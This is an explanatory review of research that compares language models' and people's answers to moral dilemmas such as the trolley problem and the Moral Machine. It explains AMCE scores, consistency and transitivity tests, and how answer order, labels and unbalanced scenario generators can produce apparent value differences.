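# When a gap between AI models and people on moral dilemmas reflects values: separating preference from difficulty, wording, answer order and translation

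## How models and people are compared on moral dilemmas

A moral dilemma is a situation in which there is a serious moral objection to every option. Philosophers and psychologists have long used short written dilemmas to study moral judgment. In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In recent years researchers have given the same dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' answers with people's. The answers often differ, and many researchers take this as evidence that the models hold different values. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the questions and how they turned the answers into numbers.

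### From answers to a choice share

An item in such a study has a scenario, a question about it and a set of permitted answers. The format is usually a forced choice, in which the respondent must give one of two answers and cannot abstain, call it a tie or explain.

To compare people's choices, researchers give many respondents the same dilemma and count their answers. If 600 out of 1,000 would pull the lever, the choice share for pulling it is 60%. A model is a single respondent, so researchers ask it the same question many times. Its answers can vary because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts this process. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable word, while higher values make it more likely to pick others. The answers can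 also change with the system prompt, which is text the operator places before the user's question, for instance to give the model a role.

The replication in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) used 1,000 runs per experimental condition for a prompt that begins "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and 100 runs for each reworded version. The standard error of a choice share p from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 85%, this is about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 3.6 points with 100. More runs reduce only this error. If something in the prompt pushes the answers in one direction, more runs won't correct it, because it affects every run.

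The model-human gap is the model's choice share minus the human one. The two shares may not describe the same kind of variation. A model's 60% describes the spread of one system's answers. A human share of 60% could come from a population in which six people in ten firmly favor pulling the lever and four firmly oppose it, or from one in which everybody wavers, and these two populations can look the same when each person answers only once.

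Researchers can also ask for one answer to each of several thousand different scenarios and average the answers. The largest body of human data on moral dilemmas has this form.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported on a website that they had opened in June 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and which was about to kill one of two groups. Under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" they clicked on the outcome they preferred. The study tested nine attributes:

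- species (humans or pets)
- number of lives (more or fewer)
- age (younger or older)
- gender (women or men)
- fitness (athletic or large)
- social status (higher or lower)
- law (pedestrians crossing legally or illegally)
- relation to the car (pedestrians or passengers)
- intervention (staying on course or swerving)

Each session had 13 dilemmas. According to Awad and colleagues' supplementary information, two dilemmas tested each of the first six attributes on that list, and one was entirely random. Each side had one to five characters from a cast of 20. The software also randomised who was in the car, whether the pedestrians had a green light, which group would die if the car did nothing, and which outcome appeared on the left. Excluding the fully random dilemmas, there were about 26 million possible scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

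The Moral Machine website collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The sample is very large but not representative, since visitors chose to come. Awad and colleagues describe them as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population with an interest in driverless cars. Preferences also differed widely between countries. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in the other two clusters. "The human answer" in later comparisons is an average that hides these differences. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the apparent preference for treating lives unequally came from the trolley-type format itself.

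To separate the attributes, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, for each one. It measures how much one attribute changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else that varied. For age the calculation is

AMCE = (share of younger groups spared) − (share of older groups spared).

Suppose respondents judge 1,000 dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one, and they spare the younger group in 745. The analyst splits each dilemma into two rows, one per group, and enters 1 if the respondent spared that group and 0 if not. The younger rows average 0.745 and the older rows 0.255, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, the value the Moral Machine study found for age.

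The two averages had to add up to 1, because every one of these dilemmas had a younger side and an older side and respondents could spare only one. If p is the choice share for the younger side, then

AMCE = 2p − 1, and p = (1 + AMCE)/2.

The difference between a model's AMCE and the human one is therefore twice the difference between their choice shares. The published analysis also weights the dilemmas to correct for uneven frequencies, so p is strictly a weighted share. The conversion depends on which groups the dilemmas pair. Awad and colleagues note that if they had given equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large, even with no change in anyone's moral views.

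Averaging can also hide how a preference depends on other features of the dilemma. A respondent might spare the young in 90% of dilemmas where they cross on green and in 59% where they cross on red. If the two kinds are equally frequent, this respondent has the same AMCE for age as one who ignores the signal and spares the young 74.5% of the time. The method also assumes that the order of the two outcomes does not affect the choice, and that earlier dilemmas do not influence later ones.

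### The same dilemmas in text

The first large attempt to run this experiment on language models was Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint published in a journal the next year. Developers have since replaced the mid-2023 models it tested several times, but much of the later work followed its pattern. Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios using the original study's method and wrote each one as two short paragraphs, "Case 1" and "Case 2", that described what the car would do, who would die and who would be spared. He instructed the models to indicate "which case is better for autonomous driving" by naming one of them. He tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI), PaLM 2 (Google) and the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 (Meta), with default settings. GPT-4 received only 10,000 scenarios because of the cost.

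Visitors saw a picture and could open a written description, while the models received only text, which described pedestrians crossing on a red signal as "flouting the law". The question also differed slightly.

In Takemoto (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly picked a case about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 almost always, and Llama 2 about 80% of the time. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it hardly ever picked one. He also dropped the other models' unclear replies, so the AMCEs describe only the dilemmas that a model answered. If a model refuses some kinds of dilemma more often than others, its AMCEs shift.

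In most of the models the answers favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people's did. Others went the opposite way from people on some attributes. PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group and those of lower status, and Llama 2 favoured passengers over pedestrians. To sum up each model in one number, Takemoto treated its nine AMCEs as a point in nine-dimensional space and measured the straight-line distance to the human point:

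D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where m is the model's AMCE for an attribute and h the human one. The two GPT models were nearest to people and PaLM 2 was furthest away.

Where models and people agreed on the direction of a preference, the models often had stronger preferences. All except Llama 2 favoured pedestrians and women more strongly than people did, and GPT-4 also more strongly favoured larger groups, law-abiding people, and humans over pets. Takemoto concluded that language models might lean towards "more uncompromising decisions" than people. He suggested that this could be because training often rewards confident predictions, or because much of the training text probably comes from Western sources.

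This conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. A respondent with the same leaning as people but less random answers will also produce more lopsided shares. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also later found that Takemoto's scenario generator had spread the attributes unevenly over the two case labels.

Takemoto's follow-up on PaLM 2 also raises doubt about whether the model understood the dilemmas. When he asked why it had chosen to sacrifice the larger group, it often replied, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." It gave the same reason when the two groups were equal in size. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but the simplest explanation here is that PaLM 2 had miscounted or had mixed up who died in which case. If so, its AMCE for number of lives is weak evidence of how it weighs them.

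### Fifty-two models, then seventy-five

The follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), kept the prompts and extended the comparison to 52 models, including later GPT versions and the Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma families. Most models answered 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios. The table gives the paper's rounded AMCE values for the GPT-4 family (versions from 2023 and early 2024) on the six attributes for which it describes that family's results. The table also gives the corresponding choice shares, calculated as p = (1 + AMCE)/2.

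| Spared group | Human AMCE | Human choice share | GPT-4 AMCE | GPT-4 choice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% | above 0.9 | above 95% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | 80% | above 0.9 | above 95% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 | 65% | 0.6 | 80% |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 55% | 0.4 | 70% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% | 0.5 | 75% |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | 60% | −0.1 | 45% |

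Five of the six rows fit the description "uncompromising", but the pattern has exceptions. The GPT-4o models had an AMCE of only 0.2 for age, against a human 0.5, so they were milder than people on one of the three strongest human preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus reversed the human preference on fitness, with values around −0.5. Gemini 1.5 Flash may be the oddest case. Two early versions favoured passengers over pedestrians at −0.7, sparing the pedestrians in 15% of choices. A later version favoured pedestrians at +0.7, sparing them in 85%, so if these numbers measure values, an update reversed them.

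Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found distances from the human point of 0.6 to 0.8 for the GPT-4 family, 0.7 to 0.8 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama models and up to 2.0 for small Gemma 2 models. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. The distance does not show which attributes a model differs on, or in which direction. A model that differs from the human value by 0.2 on all nine attributes gets D = 0.6, and so does a model that matches people on eight and differs by 0.6 on the ninth. Overshooting a human preference also adds as much to the distance as falling short by the same amount.

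Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and estimated that D, the distance between models and people, is proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By this estimate, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to people. Models that write out extended reasoning before answering were closer still, and the reasoning helped small models most. Takemoto interprets the trend as growing alignment with human moral preferences. But larger models may also be better at keeping track of who dies in which case, which alone could reduce the distance.

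### One gap and the ways to produce it

Suppose that 60% of people and 85% of a model's runs choose to divert the trolley. On the AMCE scale these shares would be 0.2 and 0.7, a wider gap than in any row of the table. With 1,000 people and 1,000 runs the 25 points are about 13 times their standard error, so sampling error is not the explanation. Each of the following could be:

- A different stance: the model leans more strongly towards diverting, and still does when logically irrelevant features of the question change.
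- Answer position: "divert" came first or had the label "A", and the model is drawn to that place or label whatever it stands for.
- Yes/no phrasing: "yes" meant diverting, and the model says "yes" more readily than people do.
- Wording: some phrase in the scenario or the question moves the model and people by different amounts.
- Choice noise: both lean the same way equally strongly, but people's answers follow the leaning more loosely and so lie nearer to 50%.
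- Translation: one side answered a translated version whose content or force had changed.
- A different test: the item draws on moral judgment in people and on something else in the model, such as recall of a famous puzzle.

Several of these factors can operate at once. Some widen a gap and others narrow it, so a model could match people at exactly 60% and still have a different stance.

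## When a pattern of answers counts as a preference

Researchers can't tell from choice shares alone whether a gap between models and people comes from different values or from something else, such as the order of the options. To claim a difference in values, they need a definition of preference that doesn't depend on one particular way of asking.

Here, a respondent's stance on a dilemma is a leaning towards one course of action that persists when logically irrelevant features of the question change. A feature is irrelevant if changing it leaves the people at risk, the available actions and their consequences the same. Two respondents have different preferences about a dilemma if their stances differ, so the difference between them must also persist when irrelevant features change.

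Suppose researchers ask the trolley question in two forms that differ only in the order of the options, and get these invented choice shares for diverting:

| Respondent | "Divert" listed first | "Divert" listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Model X | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| Model Y | 88% | 82% | 85% |

A study that used only the first form would report that both models are much more inclined to divert than people are. When the two forms are averaged, Model Y's gap remains, but Model X matches people exactly. Model X still doesn't share people's stance, because it leans the other way when the answer order is reversed.

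A model can meet this definition without having feelings or deliberating. Applying the definition requires a judgment about which features are irrelevant. Hardly anyone would defend giving a different answer because the options have swapped places, but people may disagree about whether "kill" and "sacrifice" describe the same act.

### From a gap to a difference in values

The inference from a model-human gap to a difference in values needs four premises:

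1. The model has a stable stance on the dilemma.
2. The question reads that stance, so the choice share reflects it and not some irrelevant feature of the question.
3. The study read people's stances in the same way.
4. The two stances differ.

Premise 1 can be true while premise 2 is false. A model might lean firmly towards diverting and still answer "no" to almost any yes/no question, in which case the question doesn't measure that leaning. Premise 3 fails if people saw pictures, the model read text, and the text shifted the model's answers in a way the pictures didn't shift people's. Premise 4 can fail even when the choice shares differ, if both sides have the same leaning but one follows it less consistently.

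A statistical significance test is relevant only to the last premise, and only if the other three hold. Even a sound argument of this form shows a difference on only one dilemma. To conclude that a model gives equality less weight than people do, for example, researchers need the same pattern across many dilemmas, and those dilemmas must measure that weight in both the model and people.

Most recent work on this argument concerns premise 1. Researchers have tested it by checking whether a model's answers agree across equivalent forms of a question, whether its choices between pairs fit a ranking, and whether quite different ways of asking give the same result.

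### Agreement across equivalent forms

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 established dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some models ran with several reasoning settings, so there were 23 configurations, tested over 1.35 million trials in total. Each trial was a fresh conversation at temperature 1, and only the two Gemini models received a system prompt, which was one line about following the requested format. In every dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Within each dilemma, only the question after the story varied. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

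To measure stance without a forced choice, Huang asked for ratings. A typical question asks how morally acceptable a course of action is, from 0 ("totally unacceptable") to 10 ("totally acceptable"). There were 24 rating forms, which combined:

- two number ranges (0 to 10 and 0 to 100)
- three wordings (whether the action is acceptable, whether it is right, whether one should do it)
- two directions (the high end of the scale means approval, or the low end does)
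- two targets (the greater-good course and the rule-following course)

After converting all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, Huang computed

θ = (mean rating of the greater-good course) − (mean rating of the rule-following course).

If a model gives the greater-good course 0.7 on average and the rule-following course 0.4, then θ is the difference, 0.3. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is a tie. Each call is made without access to the others, so a model can't match its earlier ratings by looking back at them. If the forms still agree, that must come from something stable in how the model responds to the dilemma.

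Equivalent forms gave fairly similar estimates of θ. The cross-form spread, which is how much the estimate varies between forms after removing random variation between repeats, ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across configurations, with a median of 0.14. The dilemmas themselves covered between 1.35 and 1.98 of the scale's two units. When Huang put yes/no questions to the same models, irrelevant features of the question moved some answers by as much as 0.9 on a scale of the same length.

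These numbers support premise 1 much more strongly for some dilemmas than for others. A model with θ = 0.8 on a dilemma will lean the same way in practically any form of it. With θ = 0.1, the typical spread is larger than the leaning, so a researcher who used only one form could easily find the opposite leaning. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model has stable moral preferences in general.

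Repeating a question in one form wouldn't have revealed this. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats made up only about 10% of the variation across forms, and 40% of repeated questions got identical answers every time. The wording mattered most, while the choice between a 0 to 10 and a 0 to 100 scale mattered very little. A model can therefore answer consistently over a thousand runs of one prompt and still change its answer when the prompt is changed.

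The ratings also showed one disagreement that is hard to dismiss. On a dilemma called "Rwanda", Gemini 3 Flash had θ = 0.99, while the average for the frontier models was −0.67. Huang read about 20 of its raw responses on the dilemmas where it differed most. Gemini 3 Flash gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it argued for the same position before rating. It also picked the sacrificial action when it answered in its own words. This consistency is what we would expect from a real difference in stance, though here the difference is between one model and other models rather than between models and people.

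The scale was built to compare answers within one model, which limits its use for comparisons with people. A value of 0.3 may not mean the same strength of leaning in another model, let alone in a person. Huang lists human choice rates for 19 of the dilemmas only as context. A second limit is that answers can be stable across rating forms but still change across situations. In an earlier collection, Huang had reached Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added its own context to the requests. The resulting values of θ differed from the later ones by 0.34 on average, more than the cross-form spread in any configuration. A stance measured in a blank conversation may not carry over to a product that adds other text to the same model's input.

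### Choices that fit a ranking

A preference should also be consistent across different choices. Suppose a respondent compares three wrongs, two at a time, and says which is worse. A boy throws rocks at grazing cows, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and an employee talks over the mayor's speech. The respondent judges throwing rocks worse than copying, copying worse than talking over the speech, and talking over the speech worse than throwing rocks. The respondent can't have been following any fixed ranking of how bad the wrongs are, because throwing rocks would have to rank as worse than itself.

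Judgments are transitive if they contain no such cycle, meaning that whenever x is at least as bad as y, and y is at least as bad as z, x is also at least as bad as z. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models meet this condition in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, including the three above, each representing one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They arranged the descriptions in six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one wrong per principle and therefore 21 possible pairs. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to reply with the number of the worse situation.

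The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with extended reasoning turned off. The researchers read the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first word of its answer, rather than running each prompt many times. This gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities, one set for each combination of model, severity block and order.

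Since the answers are probabilities, "transitive" can mean several things, and Wasson and colleagues tested three:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the choices follow at least 50% of the time on every pair.
- The high certainty model requires a single ranking that they follow at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- The general random utility model allows several rankings. Each answer may come from a different one, drawn at random from a fixed mixture.

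For three wrongs, the mixture model holds if P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) lies between 0 and 1. Some examples show how the tests come apart:

| x judged worse than y | y judged worse than z | x judged worse than z | One ranking, 50% | One ranking, 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | passes | passes | passes |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | fails | fails | fails |
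| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | fails | passes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | passes | fails | fails |

In the 80-80-40 row, a mixture of rankings that fits the first two figures must rank x as worse than y in 80% of draws and y as worse than z in 80%. Both must then be true in at least 60% of draws, and in each of those x ranks as worse than z. But the respondent judged x worse than z only 40% of the time, so no mixture of rankings fits all three figures.

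Wasson and colleagues found that 36 of the 60 sets passed the 50% test, 8 passed the 90% test, and 13 passed the mixture test. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the 50% test on 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% test on 6. No model passed any test on all 12 sets.

If every choice were a coin flip between two definite answers, only 0.24% of possible patterns over 21 pairs would be transitive, so a result of 36 out of 60 clearly shows some structure in the models' choices. The test is also strict, because one pair just on the wrong side of 50% can fail a whole set. Human raters judged the wrongs within a block to be of roughly similar severity, and cycles arise most easily in such close calls.

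The effect of order is harder to excuse. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the list of violations where no ranking existed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one block, Grok ranked a woman's swerving to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order, but sixth in the reversed order.

A model can fail a test of this kind and still have a stance. Suppose a model's underlying shares are 60% for x over y, 60% for y over z and 70% for x over z, which are transitive, but it adds 25 percentage points to whichever option comes first. If the three questions print x before y, y before z, and z before x, the observed shares are 85%, 85% and 45%, which form a cycle. Reversing every pair gives 35%, 35% and 95%, a cycle in the other direction. Averaging over the two orders recovers the original 60%, 60% and 70%. In this case premise 1 is true and premise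 2 fails.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had in earlier research. The researchers call this agreement an aggregation artifact, because for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the averaged ranking matched none of the separate rankings. The warning is fair, but they averaged over order and block at once. Averaging over the two orders of one pair can remove the effect of order and reveal a stance, whereas averaging over six blocks mixes six different sets of wrongs and can create a ranking that the model never applied to any of them. Averaging over order only and then testing each block would separate the two effects.

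Passing a transitivity test wouldn't establish much by itself either. A model that always chose the longer sentence would be almost perfectly transitive but have no moral preferences. Even a ranking that depends on what the sentences mean may not be a ranking of principles. People rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in every block, so a model that put physical care first may have been ranking by severity.

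### Different ways of asking

Rating forms and pairwise choices could each skew every answer given in that format. If two methods with little in common give the same result, a shared bias is a less likely explanation.

For this reason Huang also removed the answer options. The models read the story and the two courses of action and stated in their own words what they would do. A second model, which was not supposed to judge the dilemma itself, then recorded each answer as choosing the greater-good course, choosing the rule-following course, or making no clear commitment. To check this step, Huang had models from two families record the answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one model recorded a choice and the other recorded no clear commitment.

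Free text could have led to many evasions, but both transcribers found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. The instructions pushed for a choice (a typical prompt begins "You must decide"), so this figure doesn't show that the models would have taken sides without that pressure.

Within each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text result for each dilemma with θ. The median correlation over 21 configurations was 0.87. The free-text results correlated just as strongly with the models' forced-choice answers after Huang balanced those answers so that biases toward particular words and positions cancelled out. These correlations are good evidence for premise 1, because neither a preference for high numbers nor a habit of saying "no" can explain what a model writes in a sentence.

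The correlation shows that dilemmas with a high θ also tend to get more greater-good answers in free text, but it doesn't show whether ratings and free text would give the same size for a model-human gap. That gap is a difference in level, and the correlation would be just as high if every free-text share were 15 points higher than the ratings suggest.

### Whether there is anything to compare

Some researchers doubt that models have preferences at all. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the answer's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' average answers by more than a country's typical distance from the average across countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0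 to 1).

Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are largely "constructed responses" to how the question is asked.

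The argument works well against the claims it was aimed at, but it doesn't show that models have no stances. Always choosing "No preference" is about as consistent as answers can be. It may reflect a stance that lives count equally or a trained habit of taking the safe middle option, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Khan and colleagues allow that stable preferences may exist in some circumstances. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, mostly on opinion questions, where answers may be close together. In Huang's dilemmas, the differences between stories were many times larger than the differences between forms. The objection has to be settled case by case, by comparing the size of a leaning with how much irrelevant changes can shift it.

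A related objection is that people don't have fixed preferences to compare with either. On this view, a person facing an unfamiliar dilemma puts together an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Order and wording also affect human moral judgments, and Wasson and colleagues cite research by Landy and colleagues in which people reversed their moral preferences when the method of asking changed.

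*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) formally models one way this could happen. In the model, a person has several priorities, each with its own authority, and there is no fixed exchange rate between them. Someone may be torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, but probably doesn't care whether they save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced choice records the same kind of answer in both cases, and that answer may be arbitrary.

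Some priorities can't be applied to one case at a time. Someone who doesn't want a self-driving car to harm one group disproportionately has to know what the car does in other cases before choosing in this one. Their answers to isolated pairs may look inconsistent even though their view is coherent. This is a problem for consistency tests in general, because a respondent with too many values can fail them as well as a respondent with none.

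Still, under the definition of stance, a respondent can have one without a stored answer, as long as their leaning survives irrelevant changes. If people's leaning on a dilemma reverses when the options swap places, they have no stance on it, and there is no value gap to find. If people and the model both construct their answers but keep leaning different ways across the same range of questions, the difference is real over that range. The objection does rule out giving the model 24 forms and people just one. People remember earlier questions, so researchers can't simply ask one person all 24, but they can assign the forms at random to different people and compare the groups.

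The last objection grants that models can be consistent and denies that this tells us much. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model on dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. They then tested it on dilemmas and advice questions it had not seen in training:

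| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was twice as steady under reordering, but its judgment was no better by any of the other measures. Showing the original model four well-chosen examples had an even more lopsided effect, cutting verdict changes to 2.1% but raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. The evidence comes from one small model with a single training run per configuration. That model also scored its own framing results, although a larger model confirmed the direction of the change. This is still enough to show that a model can become steadier under reordering without its judgment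 improving.

Consistency doesn't show that a model judges well, since a respondent can hold a foolish view steadily, but whether the model's values differ from people's is a separate question. There, the second row of the table counts directly against premise 1. If two people describe the same quarrel and the model agrees with each of them, its verdict depends on who is speaking, which in most quarrels is as irrelevant as the order of the options. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues class this as a failure of validity, but it is also a failure of consistency that reordering the options would never have detected.

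## Answer position and option labels

The way a question lists its options can change a model's answer. The model may favour the option printed first or last regardless of its content (a position effect), or favour a label such as "A" or "Case 1" regardless of which option it marks (a label effect). In an ordinary list, the option labelled "Case 1" also comes first, so a model that chooses it too often could be showing either effect.

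### Three swaps

Oh and Demberg separated the two effects by rewriting Takemoto's self-driving-car dilemmas in three ways. They exchanged the labels and left the outcomes in place, exchanged the outcomes and left the labels in place, or replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". If x and y are the two outcomes, a model with a fixed habit would choose as follows:

| Form | Printed first | Printed second | Model that always takes the first slot | Model that always answers "Case 1" |
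|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Case 1: x | Case 2: y | x | x |
| Labels reversed | Case 2: x | Case 1: y | x | y |
| Contents reversed | Case 1: y | Case 2: x | y | y |
| New labels | (A): x | (B): y | x | no prediction |

A model that judges the outcomes picks the same outcome in every row. Reversing the contents shows when a model is instead choosing by position or label, but only reversing the labels shows which of the two.

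The answers of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 depended on the option labels. In the original form, it chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. When the labels were reversed so that "Case 1" came second, it strongly favored "Case 1". When the options were labeled with letters, almost all its valid answers were "(B)". The switch to letters also reversed nearly all of its apparent values, although the dilemmas were the same.

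For Mistral 7B, reversing the labels changed the chosen outcome in 10% of dilemmas, and reversing the contents changed it in 78%. This fits a position effect better than the label preference Oh and Demberg infer from it, because a model that followed a label would have chosen a different outcome when the labels were reversed.

Llama 3.1 70B was harder to classify, with changes of 37% for labels and 19% for contents. Oh and Demberg suspect that models have rarely seen a list that starts with the second label. If so, reversing the labels may confuse a model as well as reveal a label effect.

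### How unbalanced items create a value

A model that always answers "(B)" should appear to have no values. If "(B)" spares humans in half the dilemmas and pets in the other half, the model spares each equally often and its AMCE for species is 0. But Llama 2 had strong AMCEs even when it answered "(B)" almost every time, so Oh and Demberg checked the program that had generated the dilemmas.

They found that Case 1 spared the pets in 6,278 of the dilemmas about species and the humans in only 2,039. Suppose a model always answers "Case 1" without regard to the content:

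1. It spares the pets in 6,278 of 8,317 dilemmas, or 75.5%.
2. It spares the humans in the other 24.5%.
3. Its AMCE for sparing humans is 0.245 − 0.755 = −0.51.

By the usual interpretation, this model prefers pets to humans about as strongly as people prefer the young to the old. The same habit creates five more values:

| Attribute | Case 1 spares | Case 1 spares the other group | Apparent preference |
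|---|---|---|---|
| Species | pets: 6,278 | humans: 2,039 | pets, by 0.51 |
| Age | old: 6,385 | young: 2,071 | old, by 0.51 |
| Number of lives | more: 6,256 | fewer: 2,086 | more, by 0.50 |
| Social status | higher: 6,237 | lower: 2,070 | higher, by 0.50 |
| Gender | men: 6,249 | women: 2,126 | men, by 0.49 |
| Fitness | fit: 6,109 | large: 2,094 | fit, by 0.49 |

A model that always answers "Case 2" appears to have the opposite preferences, which explains why Llama 2's measured values reversed when the label it usually chose changed from the first to the second. Two other attributes were completely confounded with the labels. In all 24,831 dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, each side always had the same label, as did staying on course and swerving in the 24,805 dilemmas that compared them. For these two attributes, no analysis of the original answers can separate a model's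 values from a habit of choosing one label.

Most models have weaker habits. If Case 1 spares a group in a share q of the dilemmas, and a model answers "Case 1" at a rate r regardless of content, its false AMCE for that group is

(2q − 1)(2r − 1).

With Llama 2's 53% in the original form, this is only 0.51 × 0.06 = 0.03 for pets. So the imbalance explains Llama 2's results with letters much better than its original results, unless the model's tendency to choose Case 1 varied between kinds of dilemma.

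The distortion could be larger for GPT-4. On balanced dilemmas it chose Case 1 in 33% of its answers and Case 2 in 59%, and the rest were unclear. The same bias towards Case 2 on the original dilemmas would add about 0.15 in favor of humans, women, the young and large people. It would also shift results towards smaller groups and people of lower status, both of which PaLM 2 oddly favored in Takemoto's study. Because Oh and Demberg didn't test PaLM 2, this explanation of its results remains a guess.

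### What remained after rebalancing

Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas in which each group was as likely to be spared in Case 1 as in Case 2, and gave them to eight models. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, now had AMCEs near zero on many attributes. The first answered "Case 2" 99% of the time and the second 96%. Both still seemed to favor passengers over pedestrians, but the evidence came from the few dilemmas where they answered "Case 1". On this attribute, the first version answered "Case 1" 237 times and spared the passengers every time.

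Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences on several attributes, though many differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported.

Oh and Demberg then tested four open models on 16 forms of each balanced dilemma, combining eight versions of the prompt with both sets of labels. The eight versions included the original and the two reversals. The others changed the separators between sections, turned an instruction into a question, asked which case was better "for you", or told the model never to start its response with "I", which was meant to prevent refusals.

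| Model | Average change from original, "Case" labels | Average change from original, letters | Same answer in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.61% |

Giving the same answer in all 16 forms is a strict requirement, which coin flips would meet in 0.003% of dilemmas. If Llama 3.1 70B's changes of answer had been independent and equally likely on every dilemma, it would have met the requirement in only about 2%. It actually did so in 12.61%, which suggests that its answers were steady on some dilemmas and very unsteady on others.

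To find out which, Oh and Demberg used about 1,000 dilemmas per attribute in which the two groups differed only on that attribute. They counted a flip unless the model chose the same outcome in three forms: the original, the changed form with "Case" labels, and the changed form with letters. Coin flips would fail this test 75% of the time. These are the flip rates with the contents reversed:

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
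|---|---|---|
| Species | 87% | 4% |
| Number of lives | 65% | 16% |
| Social status | 87% | 39% |
| Age | 88% | 73% |
| Gender | 80% | 76% |
| Fitness | 87% | 78% |

Llama 3.1 70B kept its preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives. On age, gender and fitness, its choices were about as consistent as coin flips. Mistral's flip rates, averaged over all seven changes, were 36% for humans over pets and 30% for saving more lives, so Oh and Demberg credit it with both preferences too. But six of those changes leave the outcomes in their original order, and both preferences mostly disappeared when the outcomes were swapped.

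Some of these flips may be random variation, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. Repeating the unchanged prompt would show how often answers flip by chance. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't do the moral reasoning the task requires. That is a reasonable description of the smaller models, but it is too broad for Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers on species were quite stable.

### Position effects in newer models

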